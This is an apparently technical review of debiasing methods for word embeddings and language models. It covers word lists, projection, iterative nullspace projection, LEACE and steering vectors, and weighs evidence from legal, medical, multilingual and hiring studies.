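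Later legal work has moved away from projection. In *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*, Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç (2024) measured bias in BERT-type models using sentence templates and crime words from an FBI database. They reduced it by training the models further on text from the European Court of Human Rights. This method doesn't use a gender direction, but the measurement still depends on a list of crime words.

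### Why standard name lists fail in judicial opinions

Court opinions, unlike legislation, are about particular people. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, trained word vectors on more than 12 million US opinions, the oldest from 1650. They measured bias without trying to remove it, but the problems they found with word lists would affect debiasing too.

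The usual WEAT tests represent men and women by first names. A court opinion typically gives a person's full name once and then uses the surname or a pronoun. In one passage from *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 Supreme Court case on employment discrimination, "Gerald" appears once and then "Mr. Bostock" appears twice. A test based on first names therefore misses most of what is written about the people in an opinion.

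First names are also a problem because they include the names of judges, whom opinions usually identify by full name and title. Women account for only 12.3% of historical federal judicial appointments, so male names may be close to *judge* partly because most of the judges were men. Some first names also have other meanings. *Virginia*, for example, usually refers to the state.

Matthews and colleagues replaced the standard names with two lists, one of pronouns and common nouns such as *man* and *woman*, and one of judges' first names. They took the first names from a biographical database and included only those that belong to one gender at least 90% of the time. To exclude places and companies, they kept only capitalized forms, treated phrases such as "Commonwealth of Virginia" as single units and dropped names whose vectors were unlike those of other names.

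They also replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words. One new test uses positive and negative words found in the opinions themselves, starting from 20 seed words. The researchers removed *manly*, *gentlemanly* and *Bachelor* from the positive list by hand because they are obviously gendered. Another compares words for granting a legal request, such as *affirmed*, with words for denying one, such as *overruled*. In the table, a positive effect size means the male words were closer to the favourable words.

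| Words for men and women | Pleasant or unpleasant | Positive or negative in law | Grant or deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and nouns | −0.197 | 0.089 | 0.457 |
| Judges' first names | −0.495 | −0.254 | 0.603 |
| Standard first names | 0.208 | −0.198 | 0.506 |

All three lists show a link between men and successful requests. On the pleasantness test, the standard names show a bias towards men, while the other two lists show a bias towards women. Someone who checked a legal search engine with only pleasant words and pronouns might conclude that any bias favoured women and miss the link between men and winning. The biases remained when the training text was restricted to opinions from 2000 to 2020, so old cases don't fully explain them.

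*Mary–John* would be a poor seed pair for debiasing such vectors, because part of the difference between the names could come from judges with those names. Matthews and colleagues also joined words that often occur together, which produced entries such as *maternal-grandmother* and *paternal-grandfather*. A general list that exempts *grandmother* doesn't cover *maternal-grandmother*. Hard debiasing would therefore leave *grandmother* alone but remove the gender component from *maternal-grandmother*, which a family court may use to say who has custody of a child.

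### Erasing sex from medical vectors

In medicine, a patient's sex is often relevant to the prediction. Suppose 20% of women and 10% of men with some diagnosis return to intensive care. A program that can tell the sexes apart can predict both rates correctly, but if it can't, and it sees equal numbers of women and men, it will predict 15% for everyone, which is too low for women and too high for men.

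In *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) compared medical vectors with and without gender information. They trained a small BERT model on abstracts of clinical trials from 2010 to 2018. In one version they erased gender with the method from *Null It Out*, using disease and drug words labelled by their position between *he* and *she*. They used each version to represent diagnoses and medications in records from a large US hospital. The test set had 7,735 patients, 3,352 of them women.

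The two tasks were to predict how many days a patient would stay in hospital and to predict an unplanned return to intensive care or death within 30 days. Erasing gender made the medical model worse at both. For length of stay, it did worse than even a BERT that had never been trained on medical text.

Agmon and colleagues concluded that erasing a sensitive attribute is the wrong way to debias medical vectors, because the attribute carries clinical information. Their experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to. The erasure ran for 35 rounds on vectors with only 128 dimensions, so it may have removed more than a quarter of the space. They acknowledge that this could have damaged the vectors' meaning in general. Removing the same number of random directions would be a useful control, but they don't report one.

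The prediction programs also received demographic features separately. If these included the patient's sex, the programs still had that information after gender was erased from the word vectors. They would have lost only the links between sex and particular diseases or drugs, and whatever else the erasure removed.

Agmon and colleagues proposed an alternative, TeDi-BERT, which is meant to improve gender information rather than remove it. Clinical trials long excluded or under-represented women, but women's share of participants has grown. During training, a second program predicts whether an abstract dates from 2010–2013 or 2016–2018, and BERT adjusts its vectors to make this harder. This should make the vectors for older findings resemble those for newer ones, which rest on more data about women. Another term in the training objective keeps the vectors close to those of an ordinary medical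 BERT, so that BERT can't make the dates unpredictable by giving every abstract the same vector.

| Model | Error in length of stay, women | Error in length of stay, men | Readmission score, women | Readmission score, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical BERT | 4.62 days | 4.60 days | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| TeDi-BERT | 4.56 days | 4.54 days | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The readmission score is the chance that the program ranks a random patient who is readmitted above one who isn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. TeDi-BERT's gains were statistically significant but small (0.06 days is less than an hour and a half). On these rounded figures, they were the same for both sexes, so the gap between women and men didn't narrow. TeDi-BERT improved the predictions without erasing gender, but these results are only weak evidence that it reduced gender bias.

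Neither this experiment nor the one on legislation tests an exempt list by itself. Agmon and colleagues compared keeping gender information with removing it from every word. A more careful method would keep it for some medical conditions and remove it for others.

### Grading conditions by sex ratio

Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, offer a starting point for such a list. They sorted medical conditions by how much more often one sex has them:

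- **At least 99 to 1:** testicular cancer and ovarian cancer, for example
- **At least 3 to 1:** the conditions above, plus others such as colour blindness (mostly men) and osteoporosis (mostly women)
- **At most 1.25 to 1:** meningitis and cellulitis, for example

A developer could exempt the 99-to-1 conditions and neutralize the evenly spread ones, but whether to neutralize osteoporosis depends on the application. Gray and Wu class breast cancer as female but point out that men get it too, so even with a 99-to-1 ratio, someone worried about overlooking male patients might prefer a weaker association.

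To measure these associations, they used a variant of WEAT. They pooled the male and female words, drew two random pairs from the pool and computed the WEAT effect size with those pairs as the attribute sets. They repeated this 100 times and took the standard deviation of the effect sizes. If a model links the conditions with sex, the effect size swings between positive and negative depending on which words are in each set, so the standard deviation is large.

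| Model | At least 99 to 1 | At least 3 to 1 | At most 1.25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.900* | 0.833* | 0.553 |
| BERT | 0.537 | 0.555* | 0.938 |
| BioBERT | 0.727* | 0.608* | 0.558 |
| BioGPT | 0.912* | 0.596* | 0.447* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant score. BioBERT, which was trained on medical abstracts, linked sex with the conditions that really differ by sex and showed no significant link for those spread evenly between the sexes. BioGPT, also trained on medical text, linked sex with the evenly spread conditions too, and debiasing should remove that association. The size of a score means little without the significance test, since the highest score, BERT's 0.938, wasn't significant. The evenly spread group has only ten conditions, so its scores are noisy.

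Gray and Wu didn't debias any model or test whether these associations affect predictions. They leave it to healthcare professionals to judge which associations are desirable for a given use. Their results on drug side effects also show why one label per word may not be enough. Scarring is linked with women as a side effect of the blood thinner heparin sodium, but probably not of every other drug, so a list will be wrong for some drugs whether it exempts *scar* or neutralizes it.

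### Swedish, and languages with grammatical gender

A translated list brings further problems. *Gender Bias in Pretrained Swedish Embeddings* (Sahlgren and Olsson, 2019) tested how several sets of Swedish embeddings match first names with occupations. Embeddings that give each word a single vector showed the most bias, and contextual models showed the least. Debiasing didn't affect the results on this task, possibly because removing a single direction hardly changes the similarity between a name and an occupation, as with the English word clusters.

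Swedish also shows that a word's form is a poor guide to whether to exempt it. The word for nurse, *sjuksköterska*, has a feminine ending but is also the job title for men. Exempting every noun with a feminine ending would protect the stereotype that nurses are women, which debiasing is usually meant to remove.

Choosing which terms to keep is harder in languages such as Spanish and French, where nouns have grammatical gender. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) distinguishes grammatical gender, which sorts nouns into classes by the forms other words take to agree with them, from gender as personal identity and social expectations. The Spanish word for table, *mesa*, is feminine, so it appears with *la* and feminine adjectives, as *mujer* (woman) does. Because the two words appear in these similar contexts, *mesa* can end up on the female side of the gender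 direction for purely grammatical reasons.

Spanish seed pairs such as *mujer–hombre* (woman–man) differ in both social and grammatical gender, so the direction they give mixes the two. Suppose the first coordinate of a word vector is social gender and the second is grammatical gender, with female and feminine positive, and the seed pairs give the direction (0.71, 0.71). Let *mesa* (table), which has no social gender, be (0, 0.4). Its inner product with the direction is about 0.28, and subtracting the projection leaves (−0.2, 0.2). Debiasing has given *mesa* a male social component and removed only half of its grammatical gender.

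Leaving *mesa* (table) alone would avoid this, but then the exempt list has to include most of the nouns in the language. Nouns for people are harder to classify. *Víctima* (victim) is grammatically feminine whoever the victim is, so its feminine article in a Spanish court judgment doesn't indicate the person's gender. *Enfermera*, by contrast, means a female nurse, and neutralizing it could erase the difference from *enfermero*, a male nurse. Ideally, debiasing would keep that difference and remove any others, such as a stronger link between *enfermera* and *assistant*. Equalizing the two words would suit this better than neutralizing them, but it requires a list with such a pair for every occupation.

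Xiao and Li (2026) dealt with this mixture in Spanish and French by estimating a separate grammatical direction from inanimate nouns. Tables and books have no social gender, so the difference between feminine and masculine nouns for such objects should be mostly grammatical. In the example above, that direction would be (0, 1). Removing it from every word first would leave the seed pairs differing only in social gender, and *mesa* would have no gender component left to subtract. A program that chooses between *el* and *la* would still need the grammatical information, so whether to remove it depends on what the vectors are for.

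## Whether methods that learn what to remove still depend on word lists

Concept erasure takes vectors labelled female or male and works out what to remove so that a classifier can no longer predict the labels. Nobody has to choose a gender direction, but the method still depends on the labels. In the best-known experiment on word vectors, these came from the pair *he–she*, and in language models they usually come from names, pronouns or prompts that somebody chose.

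### Iterative nullspace projection

The method that *Null It Out* introduced in 2020 works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It learns a direction u and makes its prediction from the inner product x·u.
2. Subtract each vector's component along u, which makes this classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and remove its direction too.
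4. Stop when no new classifier does better than guessing the more common label, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so with two labels, n rounds remove up to n dimensions. If the last classifier fails, gender is called "linearly guarded" in the training data. This test doesn't prove that linear classifiers would fail on other words, and it doesn't cover classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still identified the labels 85.0% of the time.

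The 35 rounds broke up the clusters of male-biased and female-biased words that hard debiasing leaves behind. An overlap score between the clusters and the labels fell from 100% to 0.31%. The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.734.

### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the repeated training with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function, if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. The loss used in logistic regression is one example of a convex loss.

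One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average vector and the loss is convex, then for every linear predictor there is a constant one that does at least as well. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector, so its average output is the same for every group. Replacing each output with that average gives a constant predictor, and because the loss is convex, this can't increase the expected loss.

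Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. It first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out whatever correlates with the labels, and finally undoes the rescaling. With two labels and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

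where d is the difference between the two groups' average vectors and μ is the overall average. Every vector moves along d, by an amount that depends on how the coordinates vary together.

Removing one direction is therefore enough to defeat every linear classifier in this sense. *Null It Out* concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but the theorem suggests another explanation. The direction a classifier learns is seldom exactly d, so removing it leaves part of the difference between the averages for the next classifier to detect.

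Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already found that a single projection along d protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do, and changes fewer nearest neighbours. The 35 rounds gave better WEAT results. But most of their effects appeared after linear classifiers had failed, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues thought the extra rounds were unlikely to be removing subtler forms of bias.

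### What equal averages don't guarantee

Suppose erasure leaves four nurses and four surgeons with these values on one coordinate:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Surgeons | 0 | −1, −1, −1 |

The women's average and the men's average are both 0, so logistic regression on all eight people learns nothing about gender. Among the nurses alone, though, the same coordinate separates the man from the women perfectly. Labeling everyone below −0.5 a man and everyone else a woman also gives the right answer for seven of the eight people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average loss, not the number of correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes both points in general terms, stating that LEACE's guarantee doesn't extend to each group within a task and that equal averages don't make every linear ranking uninformative.

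The LEACE experiment used a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT vectors of their online biographies, and compared how often it was correct for women and men in the same profession. With the original classifier, erasure reduced the gap (the root mean square over professions) from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. The refitted classifier had probably learned to use gender differences within professions, which the erasure doesn't address.

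*Null It Out* accounts for this problem in its biography experiment by training each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. With 300 rounds on BERT vectors, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Labels that come from a word pair

For the experiment on word vectors, the researchers scored the 150,000 most common words by their position between *he* and *she*. They labelled the 7,500 words closest to *he* as male, the 7,500 closest to *she* as female, and 7,500 near the middle as neutral. They acknowledged that the labels came from this one direction. The method adds a search for other directions that predict the same labels.

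A calculation with LEACE shows how much of the pair survives in the result. Let h be the direction *he* − *she*, and suppose that the word vectors follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ. If the labels depend only on a word's score h·x, then d is a multiple of Σh, and the LEACE formula becomes

r(x) = x − [h·(x − μ) / hᵀΣh] Σh

LEACE gives every word the same score on h, as ordinary projection does, but it also removes the part of the other coordinates that correlates with that score.

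For example, suppose h = (1, 0) and the two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Then Σh = (1, 0.5). For the word (0.6, 0.8), projection leaves (0, 0.8), while LEACE leaves (0, 0.5). LEACE subtracts an extra 0.3 from the second coordinate because words with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one.

This is an advantage over hard debiasing. If the second coordinate represents care work, LEACE removes part of a stereotype that no seed pair contains. But if it represents childbirth, LEACE removes medical information in the same way, because the formula uses only the correlation. A different pair would also change h, and therefore what LEACE subtracts. The calculation is only a guide to what happened in the experiment, because real word vectors aren't normally distributed and the experiment used iterative projection, not LEACE.

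Labels from a single word pair are more reliable when only the most extreme words are used. The directions of two pairs typically differ by 60 degrees. If words were spread evenly, two pairs at that angle would give opposite labels to about a third of all words, but to only about one in eight of the 5% that are most female or most male by the first pair.

Agmon and colleagues used labels of this kind in a medical experiment, where such labels are harder to justify. They labelled the 2,500 most feminine and the 2,500 most masculine disease and drug words in their hospital data and split them into training and test sets. The erasure lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on the test words from 0.93 to 0.37.

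This shows that the projection removed the signal behind the labels, but not that the labels were correct. Few diseases and even fewer drugs are specific to one sex, so many of the 5,000 labels must be based on weak or accidental associations. The hospital predictions may therefore have lost accuracy partly because the projection erased drug distinctions that had little to do with sex. Comparing the labels with the proportion of women among patients with each disease would have been a useful check.

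The figure of 0.37 is also strange, because guessing between two equally common labels would score 0.5, and reversing all the classifier's answers would make 63% of them right. If the test also included neutral words, as in the original method, guessing would score about 0.33 and the result would make more sense, but Agmon and colleagues mention only feminine and masculine words.

### Labels that come from people

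The biography experiments use labels for people instead of scores for words. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations from web crawls from 2014 to 2018. People usually write such biographies in the third person, about themselves or someone they know, so the researchers could extract each subject's gender from the pronouns.

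The words *he* and *she* therefore define gender here too, but in a different way. In the word experiment, the position of *nurse* between *he* and *she* determines its label. In the biographies, the pronoun labels only the person, and the rest of the text can show which words go with women or men. The pronoun is also likely to match how the person identifies. The only labels are female and male, which, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out people who are neither.

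Occasional wrong labels should do little harm. Suppose a program mislabels 10% of the women and 10% of the men in two groups of equal size, and the errors are unrelated to the rest of the biography. The difference between the average vectors shrinks from d to 0.8d but keeps its direction. Rescaling d doesn't change the result of the LEACE formula, so LEACE removes exactly what it would with perfect labels. Errors that depend on the vectors can change the direction, and labels calculated from *he* − *she* can have such errors.

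The biographies also allow a comparison between learned removal and a plain word list. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each subject's first name and eleven words such as *she*, *his* and *mrs* before training their classifiers. With averaged word vectors, the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women fell from 0.86 to 0.71. Iterative nullspace projection, which deleted no words, lowered it from 0.896 to 0.425 on nearly the same biographies.

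Another version of that experiment represented each biography only by the words it contained, so the researchers could see what the method had learned. On average across professions, the words whose influence changed most were *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her*, in that order. Some of the other words with large changes seemed unrelated to gender, perhaps because of accidental patterns in the data. So the method recovered much of an obvious word list by itself, but someone still has to read through the other words it found.

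### Seed pairs in sentences

BERT's word vectors change with context, so a seed pair has no single difference vector. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted hard debiasing to this case. They took sentences containing words such as *he* or *mother*, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and ran both versions through the model. They used the principal components of the resulting vectors to define the gender subspace, then subtracted each new sentence vector's projection onto that subspace.

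Liang and colleagues skipped equalizing because nobody could list all the sentences that contain *man* or *woman*. Their method therefore needs no equality pairs, but it still needs seed pairs, and its users must also choose the text to put them in. Liang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, dialogue from *Friends* and transcripts of opinion videos.

They proposed that one gender subspace exists across all sentences and that varied contexts help to find it. They report that large and diverse sets of natural sentences reduced bias more than simple templates such as "This is a …". This directly supports the view that more examples make a gender direction more dependable, though it concerns the sentences rather than the seed pairs inside them.

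The results varied with the model's training. On a sentence version of WEAT's career and family test, debiasing changed BERT's effect size from 0.477 to −0.096. In a BERT trained to classify film reviews before debiasing, the effect size went from 0.036 to −0.109, so debiasing reversed a tiny bias and made it larger.

The published formula also has a centring problem like the one in the 2016 paper. It subtracts the average male vector from the male sentences and the average female vector from the female ones, which would remove most of the gender difference. The pseudocode uses a different subscript, which suggests that the program centres each pair of sentences separately, as it should.

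Retraining a model also depends on word lists. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (2021) describes fine-tuning a model on sentences that contain a listed feminine word, masculine word or occupation. The method leaves out sentences with more than one such word to avoid ambiguity. The lists therefore determine which sentences the model learns from.

### What stands for gender in large language models

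For generative models, most researchers now compute a direction by subtracting the model's average internal vector for one set of prompts from its average for another. The direction depends on the prompts in each set.

Cyberey and colleagues describe their gender vectors as needing no labelled data, because the method sorts the prompts by the model's predicted answers. But they had to list the answers that count as female or male. The female list contains *female*, *feminine*, *she*, *her*, *woman*, *girl*, their variants and the symbol ♀, and the male list is similar. These lists are short and fairly uncontroversial, but they have the same function as the seed words of 2016.

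The comparison between the ordinary difference of averages and the paper's own weighted version used the same answer lists and sentences for both. The weighted version also measures each sentence relative to the average of the neutral ones. The table shows bias scores for four of the paper's eight models, where 0 means no bias.

| Model | Before | Difference of averages | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
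| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The choice of formula can therefore matter a great deal in one model and hardly at all in another. The rule for which sentences count as gendered mattered less. Cyberey and colleagues tried eight thresholds between 0.01 and 0.3, and the weighted version's score changed by less than 0.05 in every model. This is good evidence that the score doesn't depend much on how the sentences are sorted, but the answer lists never changed, so it doesn't show how much the score depends on them.

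*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) applies the same technique to auditing. The auditors shift a model's internal vectors along the gender direction in steps and check whether the model's decisions change. They extract the direction from ChatGPT-written sentences that reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. A trait such as assertiveness may therefore cause a decision to change, and the audit would count that change as sensitivity to gender.

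*It's How You Ask* (2026) describes a direction based on style, computed from prompts written in language associated with women or with men. Adding a moderate amount of the female-associated direction made a model's answers hesitant, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The same amount in the opposite direction produced formatting errors, and larger amounts in either direction made the text degenerate. The style direction therefore includes hesitancy, which a direction computed from *she* and *he* might not.

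In search models, the gender direction depends on which documents are compared. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) computes separate directions for male against female documents, male against neutral, and female against neutral. If all three came from the same set of documents, the male–female direction would equal the male–neutral direction minus the female–neutral direction, so the three would lie in a plane. Removing only the male–female direction could then leave a model that ranks male and female documents alike but neutral documents above or below both.

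Even careful prompt pairs can differ in more than one way. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a prompt asking for a professional email with one asking for a text message to a friend. The two prompts also differ in medium and recipient. For gender, *EquiSteer* uses phrases that vary in age and number, from "a boy" and "a girl" to "an old man" and "an old woman", which should keep either property from dominating the direction.

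### Whether a direction works in a new setting

The best recent evidence for the defenders comes from hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés with different names and pronouns. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added details such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates still differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

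They computed race and gender directions from a separate collection of artificial decision scenarios in which names and pronouns signalled each person's race and gender. For each direction u, they then replaced every internal vector v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average scores. This moves every vector to the midpoint instead of to zero. In all four open models they tested, it reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. The gender results followed the same pattern as the race results, with smaller initial differences.

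This is a demanding test because the directions came from artificial scenarios but had to work on real résumés. For race, Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black university such as Howard or from a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities, and using the direction computed from names greatly reduced this bias too. This suggests that the direction captured more than the names themselves.

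They report no equivalent test for gender, where the cues in the résumés were again names and pronouns. They also didn't compare different lists of names. Their results show that the directions from one set of examples carry over well, but don't establish that another set would have produced the same directions.

The edit may also have changed more than the bias. In Gemma-3 12B, the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias can't explain the whole rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Raising half the candidates to the other half's acceptance rate would close a 12-point gap but raise the average by only 6 points.

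Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found much less stability. They studied race, using 100 names for each of four groups. Their method searches for a subspace where swapping two applicants' values should affect the model's decision in the same way as swapping their names. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, they used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions and gave every applicant the average values in those dimensions.

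The subspace learned from university admissions also worked for hiring, where it lowered the paper's bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But when the same admissions data appeared as a bulleted list instead of running text, the intervention cut the model's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the bias score fell from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the model's entire internal vector did about as well (5.05). In a small Llama model, the subspace hardly carried over.

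The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a single direction for each attribute, and edited every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer and changed a quarter of its dimensions. Removing 500 random dimensions also made their model reject everyone in the original admissions test, so Nguyen and Tan's failures may have more to do with the size of the edit than with the names.

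A third result suggests that the midpoint can be less stable than the direction. Cyberey and colleagues applied their gender vector to a test in which the model fills in a missing pronoun. In Qwen-1.8B, scores along the vector correlated at 0.82 with the model's bias, so the direction still carried relevant information. But most sentences scored as female, including many where the model preferred male pronouns, and the subtraction corrected those too little. Subtracting 1.5 times as much didn't help by itself. The correction improved only after the researchers recentred the vectors using a third of the sentences from the new test.

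## How the choice of lists affects evaluation and applications

Hard debiasing with the usual exempt list widened the accuracy gap between women and men in a program that predicts people's occupations from their biographies, while hard debiasing without an exempt list narrowed it. This is the clearest evidence that a list can change how an application behaves. The evidence on seed pairs and on the classifier comes from tests on the vectors themselves. Such tests often share words with the debiasing method, and their scores don't reliably predict how a program will use the vectors.

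### Tests that share words with the method

After neutralizing removes a direction, bias measured along that direction is always close to zero, as with the Google News and legal vectors, so this measurement can't show that debiasing worked. The overlap between the test and the debiasing method is harder to notice when the test has its own name and format.

SemBias compares four word pairs with *he* − *she*. After hard debiasing, a stereotyped pair such as *doctor–nurse* scores zero on that comparison, just like *dog–cat*, so it automatically no longer scores higher than the pairs unrelated to gender.

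In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024) ran the SemBias test on static vectors that they had trained on a small text collection. Hard debiasing lowered the share of stereotyped answers from 17.5% to 8%, close to the share for each of the two unrelated pairs (about 9.4%). Yarrabelly and colleagues attribute the good scores of hard debiasing and RAN-Debias to the *he* − *she* difference, which both the methods and the test use.

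They also repeated the clustering test on 91 stereotyped professions. The clusters matched gender 58.0% of the time before hard debiasing and 58.3% after. This only weakly supports the view that the SemBias gain was superficial, because the starting figure was already close to the 50% expected by chance, so there was little clustering to remove.

The original SemBias results provide better evidence. Of the test's 22 definition pairs, 20 were also seed words for GN-GloVe. Zhao and colleagues reported results for the 40 questions on the other two pairs separately, so subtracting those from the full results gives the scores for the remaining 400. The table shows how often the program correctly picked the definition pair.

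| Vectors | 400 questions on GN-GloVe's seed pairs | 40 questions on the other two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 90% | 25% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 75% |

GN-GloVe made all of its mistakes on the two word pairs it hadn't been trained on. With hard debiasing, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 10% to about 4% on the 400 questions that used the other pairs, but rose from 20% to 27.5% on the 40 that used those two. Testing only the 400 questions would have missed the problem.

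A short word list can also make a result look more certain than it is. When Ethayarajh and colleagues reversed WEAT's result for *door* and *curtain*, they reported a p-value of 0 both times. But with one target word on each side, there are only two ways to divide the words, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. The p-values therefore add no evidence for the reversal, though the reversal itself is real.

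### The biography experiment

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) tested hard debiasing in an application. Bolukbasi was the lead author of the 2016 method. The researchers trained a neural network on 70% of De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies to predict each person's occupation. The network took each biography as input in the form of a sequence of 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, which stayed fixed during training.

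For each occupation, they measured the gap

|P(correct | woman in that occupation) − P(correct | man in that occupation)|

and averaged it over the 28 occupations. If the network recognized 80% of male surgeons but only 70% of female ones, the gap for surgeons would be 10 points.

They compared the original vectors with two versions of hard debiasing. One neutralized only the gender-neutral words, as in 2016. The other, which they called strong debiasing, neutralized every word, including *he* and *she*. Both used the ten original seed pairs and the same equality pairs, which combined the 2016 pairs with the gendered words that De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted. They also tested leaving the vectors unchanged and deleting all of these gendered words from the biographies.

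After training, they also tested how well a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the network's final internal vector.

| Version | Occupation accuracy | Average gap | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard debiasing with exempt words | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Every word neutralized | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

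Ordinary hard debiasing made the gap 31% wider than it was with the original vectors. Neutralizing every word made it 24% narrower and barely reduced accuracy. The two debiased versions differ only in whether they exempt gendered words, so the exempt list accounts for the 5-point difference between them.

Prost and colleagues explain the result by measuring each word's contribution to a biography's gender component, which they computed as the average over its words, with negative values meaning male. In the original vectors, the average was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, and the two groups overlapped heavily. About 95% of the words were neutral. Their averages varied a lot from one biography to the next but differed little between men (−0.159) and women (−0.148). The other 5%, such as *she* and *his*, clearly separated men's biographies from women's.

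These figures imply that the exempt words account for roughly 60% of the difference between men's and women's averages. Neutralizing the other words removes the remaining 40%, but it also removes most of the random variation that had hidden the difference, so what remains is easier to detect.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The network reads words individually and can learn to pay attention to *she*, so it never had to rely on the average. The gender classifier's accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%, which seems a small change to widen the gap by 31%. The researchers also don't report how much results vary between training runs, so a difference of 0.1 points between two versions is not meaningful, though chance is a less likely explanation for a difference of 5 points.

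Even with every word neutralized, the classifier predicted gender correctly 66% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common gender. But some of that accuracy comes from the occupations themselves. According to the paper's counts, guessing gender from occupation alone would be right 63% of the time, because most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men. A network trained to recognize occupations can hardly carry less gender information than that, so little extra was left.

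A further test applied the two steps of strong debiasing separately. Neutralizing every word without equalizing gave a gap of 10.3 points, worse than no debiasing. Replacing both words of each equality pair with their average, without neutralizing anything, gave 8.0 points. Combining the two steps gave the smallest gap, 6.9 points. Neutralizing alone leaves *he* and *she* different in the other 99 dimensions, and the network can use those differences. When every word is neutralized, equalizing makes the two words of each pair identical, so the equality list determines which gendered words the network can no longer tell apart.

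### The same exemptions in a coreference program

A coreference program needs to distinguish *he* from *she*, for example to link *she* to the queen rather than the king, whereas an occupation classifier doesn't need the gender of a biography's subject. Ordinary hard debiasing roughly halved the stereotype gap in Zhao and colleagues' coreference program.

The coreference program links a pronoun to an occupation, so a neutral vector for *doctor* makes it less likely to choose *he* over *she*. Neutralizing *surgeon* can't prevent the biography network from learning from its own training data that surgeons are usually men, and the exempt pronouns still indicate the subject's gender. Exempting pronouns is therefore reasonable for coreference but harmful for biographies, and a bias score computed on the vectors wouldn't show which application they are for.

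### Whether bias scores predict application bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the common assumption among researchers that vectors with lower bias scores make programs fairer. They made vectors less or more biased by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or by moving listed words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained coreference and hate-speech detection programs using these vectors and compared the vectors' WEAT scores with the programs' errors.

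"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" found no relationship between WEAT scores and bias in applications that held across tasks, languages and types of vector. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with coreference bias in word2vec vectors but none in fastText vectors. For detecting hate speech against women in Spanish, no combination tested gave a positive correlation.

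Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left projection out of their study. They expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing application bias, because it leaves neighbouring words clustered together. The results suggest that this expectation was too pessimistic for the coreference task and too optimistic for the biography task.

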